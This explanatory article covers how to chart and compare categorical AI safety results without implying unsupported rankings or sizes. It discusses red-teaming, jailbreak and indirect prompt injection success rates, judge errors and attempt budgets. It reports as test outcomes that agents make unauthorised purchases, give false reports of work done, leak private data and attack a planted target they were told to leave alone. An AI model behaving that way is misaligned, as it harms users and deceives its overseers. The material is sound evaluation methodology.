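# Charting and scoring categorical AI safety results without implying rankings or sizes the data do not support

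## Categorical safety results and what a chart can add to them

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves in ways that its developer, its users or the public would want to prevent. Some evaluations produce a measurement, such as the number of minutes a model needs for a task. Many produce a category, such as refusal, compliance, a privacy leak or an unauthorised purchase. Developers publish counts of these categories as charts and scorecards, often in a system card, which is the report on testing and safeguards released with a model. Whoever draws the chart must order the categories, give each a colour and choose a shape to represent the counts. Few of these choices follow from the data, but readers may take any of them for a finding.

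Much of the testing is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave in unwanted ways to find its weaknesses. Suppose a tester poses as a customer of an online shop and asks the shop's AI assistant for another customer's home address. The assistant withholds the street but names the town. A judge, which can be a person, a written rule or another model, then assigns the response to categories. The refusal category describes how the model handled the request, in this case "partial answer" rather than "full refusal" or "full compliance". The failure type describes the unwanted behaviour, in this case "privacy leak". Over 200 attempts of various kinds, the judge might record 30 privacy leaks, 15 unauthorised purchases and 5 pieces of dangerous medical advice. These figures are a categorical result because the judge records each outcome as belonging to a class, not as a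 measured quantity.

### Four scales and a dispute about them

The usual vocabulary for what such labels can support comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) thought the dispute was about the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed calling any assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules a measurement, then classifying the resulting scales by how much the numerals can be changed without losing the information they carry.

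| Scale | What one can establish about two cases | Changes that leave the scale intact | Statistics that become available | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether they are the same | Any one-to-one relabelling | Number of cases, most frequent class | Football players' numbers |
| Ordinal | Which is greater | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
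| Interval | Whether differences are equal | x′ = ax + b | Mean, standard deviation | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Whether ratios are equal | x′ = ax | Coefficient of variation | Length, weight, counts |

The statistics in the rows above each scale are also valid for that scale. Failure types are nominal by this test, because an evaluator who codes privacy leaks as 1 and unauthorised purchases as 2 can swap the codes without losing information. Refusal categories seem ordinal, since a partial answer reveals more than a refusal and less than full compliance. But the distances between these categories are not fixed. When a user asks for someone's address, naming only the town might be nearly harmless or nearly as bad as giving the whole address. Stevens warned that means of ordinal data are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, though he conceded that psychologists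 often got fruitful results from them. In safety work, people commonly compute such means by averaging severity levels.

Many statisticians disliked the rule that people drew from this scheme, which was that the scale type of the data determines which statistics an analyst may compute. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) collected the objections in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. Their central objection is that data do not have one fixed scale type. Their best example is a raffle at a reception, where guests received tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. Guests correctly read the winning number in three ways. One guest checked whether it matched her own, which treats 126 only as a label. She then looked around and remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. A man with ticket 56 saw that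 he had come too early to win, which uses only the order.

The order of refusal categories from good to bad similarly depends on the request. Full compliance is the worst outcome if the request was dangerous, but the order reverses if it was harmless, because full refusal is then the failure. Velleman and Wilkinson also point out that some data fit none of the four types. Percentages, for example, which are very common in safety results, have a floor and a ceiling, so one cannot shift or stretch them freely.

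The objection is strong against software or textbooks that forbid a calculation in advance. It is much weaker against using scale types to judge a conclusion, as Velleman and Wilkinson acknowledge. They want the analyst to start with a question, reach a conclusion, and then check whether the data could reasonably have the scale that the conclusion needs. Measurement theorists who disagree hold that the scale must constrain the choice of statistics from the start, but a person can judge a chart without settling that dispute.

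To check a chart, it is enough to ask what information a reader's likely conclusion requires. Two counts can show that privacy leaks were more frequent than unauthorised purchases, but not that they are the more serious problem, because that requires ranking failure types by harm. The raffle guests could infer more from their tickets because they knew how the organisers had handed them out. A reader who wants to rank failure types needs comparable extra knowledge, such as a stated rule for severity.

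### The category and the count in it

Failure types may be nominal, but the number of cases in each type is on a ratio scale. Stevens calls counting the foremost ratio scale, so basic that people rarely mention it when discussing measurement. Thirty privacy leaks are twice as many as fifteen unauthorised purchases, so a bar twice as long shows the difference correctly.

So each bar pairs an unordered label with a length that has a true zero and true ratios. Viewers interpret a length as a quantitative value, as Heer notes in *Visual Encoding*, a lecture for a University of Washington data visualisation course. If they do not read the axis title to see which quantity is shown, they can easily take the longest bar for the biggest problem. In the invented example that would be a poor inference, because five pieces of dangerous medical advice could matter far more than thirty leaked town names.

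### Mackinlay's expressiveness criterion

Mackinlay (1986) formalized this worry in *Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information*. He was building APT, a program that would design charts automatically, so he needed tests that a program could apply. He treated charts as sentences in graphical languages. A set of facts is expressible in such a language if the language contains a sentence that encodes every fact in the set and no others. Heer translates this requirement as "Tell the truth and nothing but the truth".

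A chart can fail by leaving out information. Mackinlay proves this for a simple design that places one mark for each item along an axis. A mark cannot sit in two positions, so the design cannot show an item with two values. The same problem arises in safety data when one response has two failure types, for example when the assistant leaks an address and also buys something. A chart with one dot for each response has to drop a label. A bar chart that counts labels keeps both, but its bars may add up to more than the number of failed responses.

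A chart can also fail by adding information that is not in the data. Mackinlay's example is a bar chart of 1979 cars, with one bar for each car and the bar's length standing for the car's country of origin. He argues that most people read bar lengths as ordered or quantitative. The chart therefore implies an order among the countries that the data do not contain, "as if the USA cars were longer or better than the other cars". He instead proposes a plot with a plain mark at the intersection of each car and its country.

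Even the remedy depends on a convention. Mackinlay admits that people sometimes read an order into the sequence of labels on an axis, which would spoil the plot as well. He sets this aside because the standard convention is to ignore the sequence. That is reasonable for someone writing a program, but he did not test whether readers follow the convention.

Mackinlay's car example does not rule out bar charts of counts, because its bars do not show counts. APT's rule permits a bar chart when each member of a non-numeric set has a number attached and there are fewer than 20 bars, a limit meant to keep the chart readable. A chart of how many cases fell under each failure type meets that rule. By the letter of the criterion, the ordinary bar chart of safety failures is therefore fine, and the unsupported fact comes in afterward, when a reader takes frequency for severity. Whether the chart encodes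 that reading depends on the conventions readers follow, which can be learned only by asking them.

### Which encodings suit which data

An encoding is the visual property, such as position, length, area or hue, that carries a piece of data in a chart. *Are We There Yet?* (Zeng and Battle, 2021) reviews 59 papers that compare chart designs by how well people perceive them, and summarises the theoretical guidance on which encodings suit which type of data. Most of that guidance goes back to Mackinlay. The table below follows this summary, with rows for position and length added from Mackinlay's paper. "Quantitative" covers both interval and ratio data.

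| Encoding | Nominal data | Ordinal data | Quantitative data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on an axis | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable |
| Length | Avoid | Suitable | Suitable |
| Area | Avoid | Suitable | Suitable |
| Colour saturation | Avoid | Suitable | Suitable |
| Colour hue | Suitable | Partly suitable | Partly suitable |
| Texture | Suitable | Suitable | Avoid |
| Shape | Suitable | Avoid | Avoid |
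| Orientation | Suitable | Avoid | Avoid |

The reason for "Avoid" differs between columns. Length, area and saturation are bad for nominal data because viewers will probably perceive an order that the data lack. Shape is bad for quantities because viewers usually perceive no order in it, so the chart loses the order in the data. Hue is only partly suitable for ordered data because viewers perceive an order in stretches of the spectrum but not in the whole. An ordinary bar chart of failure counts follows the table because it uses position for the nominal label and length for the count. If the designer also shades the failure types from pale to dark, saturation shows the nominal label too, which implies an order among the types.

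Mackinlay also ranked the encodings by how accurately people should be able to read them. In the version that Heer teaches, position comes first for every type of data. For quantities, length ranks second of thirteen and hue ranks ninth, and the two swap places for nominal data.

The evidence for these rankings is uneven. Experiments by the statisticians Cleveland and McGill supported the basic properties of the ranking for quantities. Mackinlay extended it to ordinal and nominal data, and wrote that the extension had not been empirically verified. Heer's slides still label the rankings as conjectured. Zeng and Battle report that in a later experiment by McColeman and colleagues, even the quantitative ranking did not hold for a different task, and other factors, such as the number of values in the chart, affected performance more than the encoding did. They also cite work by Chung and colleagues,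 who found that people can order shapes and textures that differ in something countable, such as the number of spikes. Ordinal data, which include refusal categories and severity levels, have been studied least.

Quadri and Rosen (2021), in *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task*, add that nobody has replicated most findings in this field, and that results from contrived laboratory tasks may not transfer to real charts. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) urges researchers to stop running such studies, though it accepts their finding that hue suits ordered quantities poorly. The rankings are still standard teaching. Lamkin, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?*, analysed 38 course syllabi and wrote a 14-question test of visualisation design, using Mackinlay's rankings for the core theory questions. The table is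 a sensible default for designers, but it cannot show that a particular chart misled anyone.

### Errors in drawing and unsupported messages

Some misleading charts contain a plain error. The bars may not match the printed numbers, as in OpenAI's launch presentation for GPT-5 in August 2025, or the axis may start well above zero, so that the bar lengths are not proportional to the values. Lamkin and colleagues open their test with such a cut-off axis, which they call an established deceptive tactic. Anyone who has the numbers can find and correct these errors without knowing how people read charts.

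Other charts pass that check but still leave readers with a conclusion that the data do not support. Comparing such a chart with the table of numbers will not reveal the fault, because every bar has the right length and every label is true. The designer has to look at the arrangement, colours and words instead. *The Arrangement of Marks Impacts Afforded Messages* (2023) hypothesised that the order of bars influences how strongly viewers take away a ranking, and that dividing a mark into parts, as a pie chart or stacked bar does, influences how strongly they see parts of a whole.

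With categorical safety results, four unsupported messages need watching for:

1. An order among categories. A reader concludes that privacy leaks are worse than unauthorised purchases because their bar comes first, or is the longest or the darkest.

2. A size of difference. The ratio of 30 leaks to 15 purchases is real, but "twice as dangerous" is not in the data. Likewise, three evenly spaced shades for full refusal, partial answer and full compliance make the two steps look equal when nobody has measured either.

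3. An order among systems. One assistant leaks private data in 30 of 200 attempts and another in 33 of 200, and the chart lists them as first and second. The gap could be chance, or the testers could have given the two assistants different requests.

4. A meaningful total. An early chart-drawing program that Mackinlay describes, Gnanamgari's BHARAT, chose a pie chart only when the user had indicated that the values could be summed to a meaningful total. The 30, 15 and 5 failures in the invented example make 50 labels. If four responses earned two labels each, only 46 responses failed, and the slices of a pie are not shares of the failed responses. Even with no overlap, the sum of 50 counts a leaked town name and a piece of dangerous medical advice as one failure each.

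## Establishing what was counted and what may be compared

Any of these four messages can come from the data rather than the chart's design, because the numbers may not be comparable. In a fictional test round, a tester gives 800 tasks to an office assistant, an AI agent that can manage files, send messages and buy things online. Each task is one attempt to provoke one type of failure, and the judge records only whether that failure occurred.

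| Failure type | Failures | Attempts | Rate | Failures as a share of all 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 24 | 400 | 6% | 3% |
| False report of work done | 12 | 120 | 10% | 1.5% |
| Privacy leak | 10 | 200 | 5% | 1.25% |
| Unauthorised purchase | 6 | 50 | 12% | 0.75% |
| File deletion | 0 | 30 | 0% | 0% |

A bar chart of failure counts puts harmful instructions first, with a bar four times as long as the one for purchases. A bar chart of failure rates puts purchases first and harmful instructions third. Both charts are accurate, but the orders differ because the tester made half of all attempts on harmful instructions and only one in sixteen on purchases.

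The percentages in the last column don't correct for this. Each is a count divided by the same 800, so their order is the same as that of the counts. A rate corrects for unequal testing only if its denominator is the number of attempts that could have produced the failure being counted.

How the evaluator divides the categories also affects the charts. Suppose she splits harmful instructions into four subtypes, such as weapons, drugs, fraud and hacking, with 6 failures each. False reports now has the tallest bar in the count chart, with 12, and each subtype's bar is level with purchases, although the assistant's behavior hasn't changed. If each subtype had 100 attempts, its rate is still 6% and the rate chart keeps its order. An uneven split can change that order. If the 6 fraud failures came from only 30 attempts, fraud would have a rate of 20% and would top the rate chart.

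Developers sometimes merge or rename test categories between reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) merges the "hate" and "harassment" tests because they overlapped, and renames "violence" as "gore" without changing the test. A reader comparing bars from successive cards could mistake gore for a new category, and would find no earlier bar that matches the merged one.

Before drawing, then, the designer needs to know five things about a test round:

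1. What one case is: a prompt, a response, a whole run or a goal.
2. Whether one case can belong to several categories.
3. How many cases could have shown each outcome.
4. How the tester chose the cases.
5. How many attempts each goal received, and how many of them had to succeed.

### Units and overlapping labels

The 50 purchase attempts could be 50 different scenarios or 10 scenarios run five times each. Either way, the assistant failed in 6 attempts, or 12%. But the share of scenarios in which it failed at least once depends on how many scenarios there were. With 50 scenarios, that share is also 12%. With 10, it could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, because the 6 failures could fall in as few as two scenarios or as many as six.

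Conversation scores also depend on what is counted. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the standard tests check whether the model's final response breaks policy, while the simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm measure the share of all assistant messages that comply. A conversation with 20 assistant messages, of which only the tenth breaks policy, would score 95% by message, pass if the judge reads only the final response, and fail if the judge checks whether any message broke policy. The message share also gives long conversations more weight than short ones.

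Safety results can point to different areas of concern depending on whether the unit is a single request or a conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares that model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. On single requests, the newer model gave harmless responses slightly less often, mainly when the request concerned illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. The test material probably differed too, so one cannot attribute the contrast to the unit alone. Still, a chart of "regressions by harm area" would show different regressions depending on which results the designer used.

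The invented round avoids overlapping labels by allowing each attempt only one possible label, so it can miss a second failure in the same attempt. If the assistant buys a printer without permission and then tells the user that it bought nothing, the judge records the purchase but not the false report. Suppose the evaluator goes back to the logs, checks the 50 purchase runs for false reports as well, and finds 4 among the runs that had already failed. There are now 56 labels on 52 failed attempts. False reports rise from 12 to 16, but the attempts checked for them rise from 120 to 170, so the rate falls from 10% to 9.4% even though the assistant's behavior has not changed.

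Separate bars, each with its own denominator, show every label without ranking them by severity. A note should give the number of runs with more than one label. The evaluator could instead use a pie or stacked bar by giving each run only its most serious label, which brings the total back to 52. But this requires a severity ranking and leaves out four false reports, because those runs are counted only as purchases.

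### Denominators, zeros and pooled rates

In the invented round, only 30 tasks gave the assistant a file it could wrongly delete, and it wrongly deleted none. File deletion has the best-looking result but the least testing, and the uncertainty around 0 out of 30 is large. A bar chart would show no bar for this result, and readers could easily conclude that the assistant does not wrongly delete files.

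For one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target, which the model was not supposed to attack, in the surrounding test system. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the test covers two planted services in unusually difficult exercises, and that the zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. A chart of this result should label the bar "attacks on planted targets", because "unauthorised actions" would cover much more than was tested.

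Refusal categories need separate denominators for harmful and harmless requests, since refusal is a failure only for the harmless ones. If a tester pools 100 of each and reports 20% refusals, readers can't tell whether the model refused 40 harmful requests or 40 harmless ones. OpenAI's card keeps the two separate by plotting safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones.

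Pooling failure types also makes the result depend on how many attempts the tester chose to run for each task. The invented round has 52 failures in 800 attempts, an overall rate of 6.5%. If the tester had run 200 purchase attempts instead of 50, with the same 12% failing, the total would be 70 out of 950, or 7.4%, even though the assistant was no worse. Readers can use an overall rate, such as the one at the top of OpenAI's table of misaligned outcomes, to compare systems only if each system faced the same mix of tasks.

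### Where the testers looked

In open-ended red teaming, testers choose their own targets and may report the attacks that worked without recording the ones they gave up on. The resulting counts reflect the testers' interests as well as the system's weaknesses. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or evaluate collections of adversarial prompts. They argue that the choice of prompts determines which harms an evaluation can reveal. Most of these collections are in English, for instance, and harms to young people or migrants may go unexamined if nobody writes prompts about them. A short bar on a chart of red-teaming results might therefore mean that a failure is rare, or that few people tried to cause it.

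Participants in a single contest can put much more effort into attacking some models than others. Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI security, ran a month-long competition with the UK AI Security Institute in which participants attacked 22 models. They made 1.8 million attempts and achieved about 62,000 "breaks". OpenAI's o3 had the fewest breaks, with 349, but the organisers had added it near the end, and participants held only 13,958 chats with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode had 1,613 breaks in 110,089 chats. That is 1.47 breaks per 100 chats, while o3 had 2.50, the sixth-lowest rate of the 22 models.

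Gray Swan sensibly ranks the models by rate, but differences in rate can still partly reflect how the competition was run. Participants decided how long to keep attacking each model. Prizes for the first person to break a given model on a given behaviour gave them a reason to seek out targets that nobody had yet broken. The organisers also released the 44 target behaviours in four waves, so a model that joined late may have faced a different mix of tasks and more practised attackers. The company says the overall rate does not capture the full security picture.

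Open-ended red teaming is still useful for finding problems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes much of it as an "existence proof", in which one example shows that a failure can happen and the tester need not have counted anything. If the testing was only meant to show that failures can happen, a written list of examples suits the result better than a bar chart.

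### Challenge sets and frequency in use

Many developers test their models on fixed sets of difficult cases. The number of cases in such a set is known exactly, but the cases are not a sample of what users do. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from challenging conversations in real use, focusing on cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". If a model failed on 10% of the self-harm cases and 5% of the gore cases, that would not show that users see twice as many failures about self-harm. They might see fewer if difficult conversations about self-harm are much rarer than those about gore.

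The choice of test prompts can also bias a comparison between two models. One of OpenAI's tests uses a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. Other AI models were instructed to write these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the company expected lower refusal rates from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than from Astra. Similarly, if an exam contained only questions that one pupil got wrong last year, a second pupil of equal ability would probably do better on it. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which helps to show that Astra did not merely learn one attacker's style, but the older models are still at a disadvantage. The results are decent evidence that Astra resists attacks that worked before, and weaker evidence about how much safer it is in general.

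Estimating how often a failure occurs requires test cases that resemble real use. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final response in each, and labelled the new responses automatically. From this simulation it forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy. Rates for different failure types can be compared as frequencies because they all come from one sample of conversations. The sample excludes conversations with images or other media, and conversations from users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI adds that the automatic labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour.

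### Two conditions for comparing attack success rates

The figure safety researchers compare most often is the attack success rate. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, this is the share of attack goals that the attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that succeeded, as the name suggests. A goal is usually one harmful request, and studies differ in what they count as achieving it.

They treat each reported rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, which nobody observes directly. Defining this probability requires specifying a population of goals, a criterion for success and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources. They then set two conditions that together suffice for a meaningful comparison.

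The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, given the conclusion someone wants to draw. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Recruiting more patients would make each figure more precise but would not make the comparison any better.

The second condition, measurement validity, requires that each reported rate accurately measures the probability it stands for. A rate can meet this condition even if the definition behind it is poor. For example, an evaluator who defined an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" could still measure the rate of such responses perfectly.

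Running the same test on two versions of a model does not guarantee that the results are comparable. If the developer trained the newer version on the test questions, the test no longer measures the same thing. Tests with different content can still be comparable. For example, an evaluation of toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and French, but both versions can apply the same definition of toxic speech.

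Comparisons between harm areas tend to fail on coherence because researchers usually write a separate list of requests for each area, and nobody calibrates how difficult the lists are. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The invented round has the same weakness. Perhaps the tester wrote subtle traps to provoke purchases but crude requests for private data. In that case, the gap between 12% and 5% reflects the tester's writing more than the assistant's behaviour. So the rate chart is better than the count chart, but it cannot show that the assistant is more prone to unauthorised purchases than to privacy leaks. Chouldechova and colleagues allow an exception if the requests in both areas come from real use, because the rates then show which kind of harmful request the system complies with more often in practice.

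Requests can also be a poor test of the category they are assigned to. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study by Chu and colleagues that used 160 "harmful" requests in 16 categories. Models complied with many of them even without an attack, at rates between 0.8 and 0.94 in some categories. One request in the "adult content" category asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the 10 requests in the "political activities" category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one, would be borderline for seven, and would be clearly acceptable for two. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks succeeded most often in this category, at rates over 0.80 on two OpenAI models. It would therefore have the tallest bar in a chart of their results, even though most of the successes counted could be harmless answers.

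### The number of attempts

The clearest failure of coherence in the paper is a comparison of two methods for getting a chat model to comply with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one. Their method collected 392 responses to each request, 8 under each of 49 text-generation settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge. The established method collected only one response per request.

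If each response independently has a probability p of counting as a success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that chance is 98%, so a method that rarely works can get a near-perfect score if it is given enough attempts.

Real attackers can also try many times, which is a good reason to measure success over many attempts, as the figure of 0.89 does, but the same reason applies to both methods. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test. The established method produces 500 candidate attacks on the way to its final one, so researchers could count it as successful if any of 392 of these succeeds.

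They also repeated part of the experiment on Llama 2, an older family of models from Meta. For the larger chat model they tested, the success rate of a single response stayed around 0.2 under most settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. More random settings lowered the probability of success for many requests, but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for many others, and a slight chance adds up over 49 attempts.

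Suppose every request to one system has a 10% chance of success at each attempt, while for a second system, one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do. Both have a single-attempt success rate of 10%. With ten attempts per request, the first system's rate rises to 65% and the second's stays at 10%. A chart that shows results for only one number of attempts will make the systems look either equally safe or very different, depending on the number chosen.

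Repetition alone was a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from the study by Chu and colleagues, undisguised, to the smaller Llama 2 chat model. They allowed 50 responses to each request, and for 83% of the requests at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 specialised methods in the original study had reached 88% on that model with a similar number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, and it is hard to conclude from the 88% that the specialised method added much.

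More recent results depend just as much on the number of attempts allowed. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during its work. On 1,810 selected attacks, the estimated success rate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Each rate is the probability of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged over the behaviours the attackers wanted to provoke. The card attributes the 8.5% to Astra with safeguards on but does not state whether Sol had them too, so a designer should find out before charting the two rates together.

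It is tempting to conclude that Astra is about three times as safe. Suppose that every scenario has the same chance of success at each attempt. Then the reported figures imply the following rates for other budgets:

| Attempts per scenario | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3.5 |
| 15 (reported) | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 88% | 45% | 2.0 |

The order stays the same, but the ratio shrinks as the attacker gets more attempts. The assumption of equal chances is also unlikely to hold. If 8.5% of the scenarios always succeeded against Astra and the rest never did, its rate would be 8.5% for any number of attempts. Converting a rate from one number of attempts to another requires the results of the individual attempts. The label on such a bar therefore has to include "within 15 attempts".

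The same card reports that Astra resisted indirect prompt injection in 99.79% of cases in OpenAI's own tests, averaged over every query the model received. Plotting the implied failure rate of 0.21% next to the 8.5% would be misleading, because the two figures come from different attacks and count different things. The 0.21% is a rate per query, while the 8.5% covers 15 attempts.

Studies also differ in ways that the term "attack success rate" doesn't show. Some researchers tune an attack on the same requests they use to score it, while others score it on new ones. Some look for one attack that works on every request, while others allow a different attack for each. Suppose one attack succeeds on requests 1 to 4 out of 10, and another succeeds on requests 4 to 7. Each attack has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each request succeeds on 70%. According to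 Chouldechova and colleagues, researchers have used "Top-1" for both kinds of figure.

### Errors by the judge

Even with the same requests and the same number of attempts, a comparison can go wrong because of the judge. A judge makes two kinds of mistakes: it misses some responses that really are harmful, and it flags some that are safe. The true positive rate is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe responses that it flags. If a is the true attack success rate, the expected reported rate is

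reported rate = (true positive rate × a) + (false positive rate × (1 − a)).

Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case with two equally safe systems. Both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the first system scores 0.46 and the second 0.60.

One can work out the judge's errors from these figures. At a true rate of 0.5, half the responses are harmful and half are safe. An accuracy of 0.8 then requires the true positive rate to exceed the false positive rate by 0.6. The reported rate is half the sum of the two, so they must add up to 0.92 for the first system and 1.20 for the second. The only solutions are 0.76 and 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. For 1,000 responses from each, this gives:

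| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful responses that the judge flags | 380 | 450 |
| Safe responses that the judge flags | 80 | 150 |
| All flagged responses | 460 | 600 |
| Correct judgements | 800 | 800 |

The judge is stricter with the second system, but its accuracy is the same on both because the two kinds of error happen to balance out. Stating that "the judge was 80% accurate on both systems" would therefore falsely reassure readers. More testing would not help, since both scores would converge on the wrong values.

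If the evaluator knows the two error rates for each system, she can correct the scores by rearranging the formula:

a = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

This gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 for both systems. To estimate the error rates, people need to check a sample of responses from each system by hand and agree on what counts as harmful. Agreeing is the harder part for contested categories such as hate speech. The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all responses from a given system.

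The numbers in this case are artificial, but the problem occurs in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges ranked the same pair of Anthropic models in opposite orders. A rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. At least one of these judges must be seriously wrong about at least one of the models, but a bar chart of either judge's scores would not reveal the error. Other researchers have found that AI judges favour their own outputs, and that some judges mistake nonsensical replies for successful attacks.

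As a remedy, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method, which few jailbreak studies do. They also found that papers frequently define attack success rates ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation. A comparison usually can't be repaired afterwards unless the testers kept detailed records. Each record should identify the goal, the attempt, the system's settings, the response and every label the judge assigned.

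### Permitted comparisons

Results from different developers are hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) observe in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that AI companies often test different things, and may use different versions, tools or settings even for a benchmark with the same name. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores even between its own cards, because its policies, judges and test sets change over time.

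The table lists what a designer may compare with each type of data. Every comparison in the middle column also depends on sampling error, and none supports a claim about which failure does more harm.

| Type of data | What one may compare | What one may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from open-ended red teaming, with no record of attempts | Nothing numerical; each example shows that a failure can happen | That one failure type is more common, or one system safer |
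| Failure counts with unequal or unknown numbers of attempts | How many failures of each type the testers recorded | Which failure the system is more prone to |
| Rates for several failure types, each from its own set of tasks | How often each set of tasks produced its failure | That the system is weaker in one area than in another |
| Counts of labels that can overlap | The rate of each label, using its own denominator | Shares of a total |
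| Overall rates across several failure types | Systems that faced the same mix of tasks | Differences between systems with different mixes |
| Rates for two systems with the same cases and number of attempts, and a judge whose errors are known for each | Which system failed more often on these cases | How often either system fails in use |
| Attack success rates with different numbers of attempts | Nothing, until someone recalculates them for the same number | Which system is safer, or which attack is stronger |
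| Results on cases chosen because an older model failed them | Whether a newer model handles those cases better | How much safer the newer model is in general |
| Rates from a sample of real or simulated use | How frequent different failures are among the users and conversations sampled | How frequent they are among other users or in other products |
| Scores from different developers or successive system cards | Only scores for which the cases, settings, attempts and judging match | Rankings based on categories or benchmarks that merely share a name |

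## Choosing the order of categories and systems

Even when the numbers in a chart are comparable, one item has to come first, and readers may take it for the worst or the best. The designer should order the items by a rule and state that rule next to the chart. Five rules cover most safety results.

| Rule | What it helps readers do | What it can imply | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| By value, highest first | Find the extremes and compare similar values | That the top category is the gravest, or the top system the most dangerous | When the differences are mostly chance or reflect testing effort |
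| Alphabetical | Find a name they already know | Little, unless readers expect a ranking | When the order hides large, well-supported differences |
| By a published taxonomy | Match categories across reports that use the same taxonomy | That the taxonomy lists the gravest harms first | When its sequence has nothing to do with harm |
| By a severity rule fixed before testing | See the most harmful failure types first, however rare | That every case in a higher category is worse than every case in a lower one | When a category mixes trivial and grave cases |
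| By release date, for systems | Follow one developer's models over time | Steady progress | When the test changed between releases |

### The dispute over sorting by value

Charting guides usually recommend sorting by value. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), in *Ordering in charts*, tells designers to sort bars from highest to lowest rather than alphabetically, because this makes categories easier to compare. The statistician Howard Wainer, quoted in SAS's *Tip: Avoid alphabetical order for a categorical axis in a graph*, also argued against alphabetical order: "we are almost never interested in seeing Alabama first". In a chart of twelve harm areas, sorting by value lets readers find the three highest rates without measuring any bars and puts bars of similar length side by side.

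Storytelling with Data's *order in the sort* warns that the usual ways of sorting assume that the categories have equal weight and no natural order. Failure types rarely have equal weight, so the standard advice to sort by count usually does not apply to them.

Sorting can also make chance look like a pattern. Suppose five assistants each have a true failure rate of 10%, and a tester makes the same 200 attempts on each. On average, the highest failure count will be about 25 and the lowest about 15, so the sorted chart will step down from about 12.5% to 7.5%. If the tester repeated the round, the assistant at the top would have only a one-in-five chance of ranking first again.

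Unequal testing effort can distort an order based on rates as well as one based on counts, because rates from few cases are often extreme. *Analytics & Reporting*, from the red-teaming platform Dreadnode, gives an example with seven attack goals for harmful content and three for fairness and bias. If an attacker has a 50% chance of achieving each goal, the category with three goals has a 25% chance of scoring 0% or 100%. With seven goals, that chance is under 2%. Lightly tested categories therefore tend to land at the top or bottom of a sorted chart, where readers look first.

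Sorting by value is still best when the question is about size and the values are comparable. If several systems faced the same cases and differ by a wide margin, the designer should sort them by failure rate. Failure types in a sample of real use should also be sorted by value if readers want to know which happens most often. A fixed order is better for failure types that were each measured on their own set of tasks. With only five bars, readers lose little from a fixed order, especially if each bar has its number printed beside it.

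A fixed order also makes several charts easier to compare. If the designer sorts each assistant's failures separately, privacy leaks might come second in one chart and fourth in the next. Irizarry's *Order categories by a meaningful value* avoids this in a chart of web browsers in two years by ordering both panels by the two-year average. A designer charting safety results could just as well use the test plan's order in every panel.

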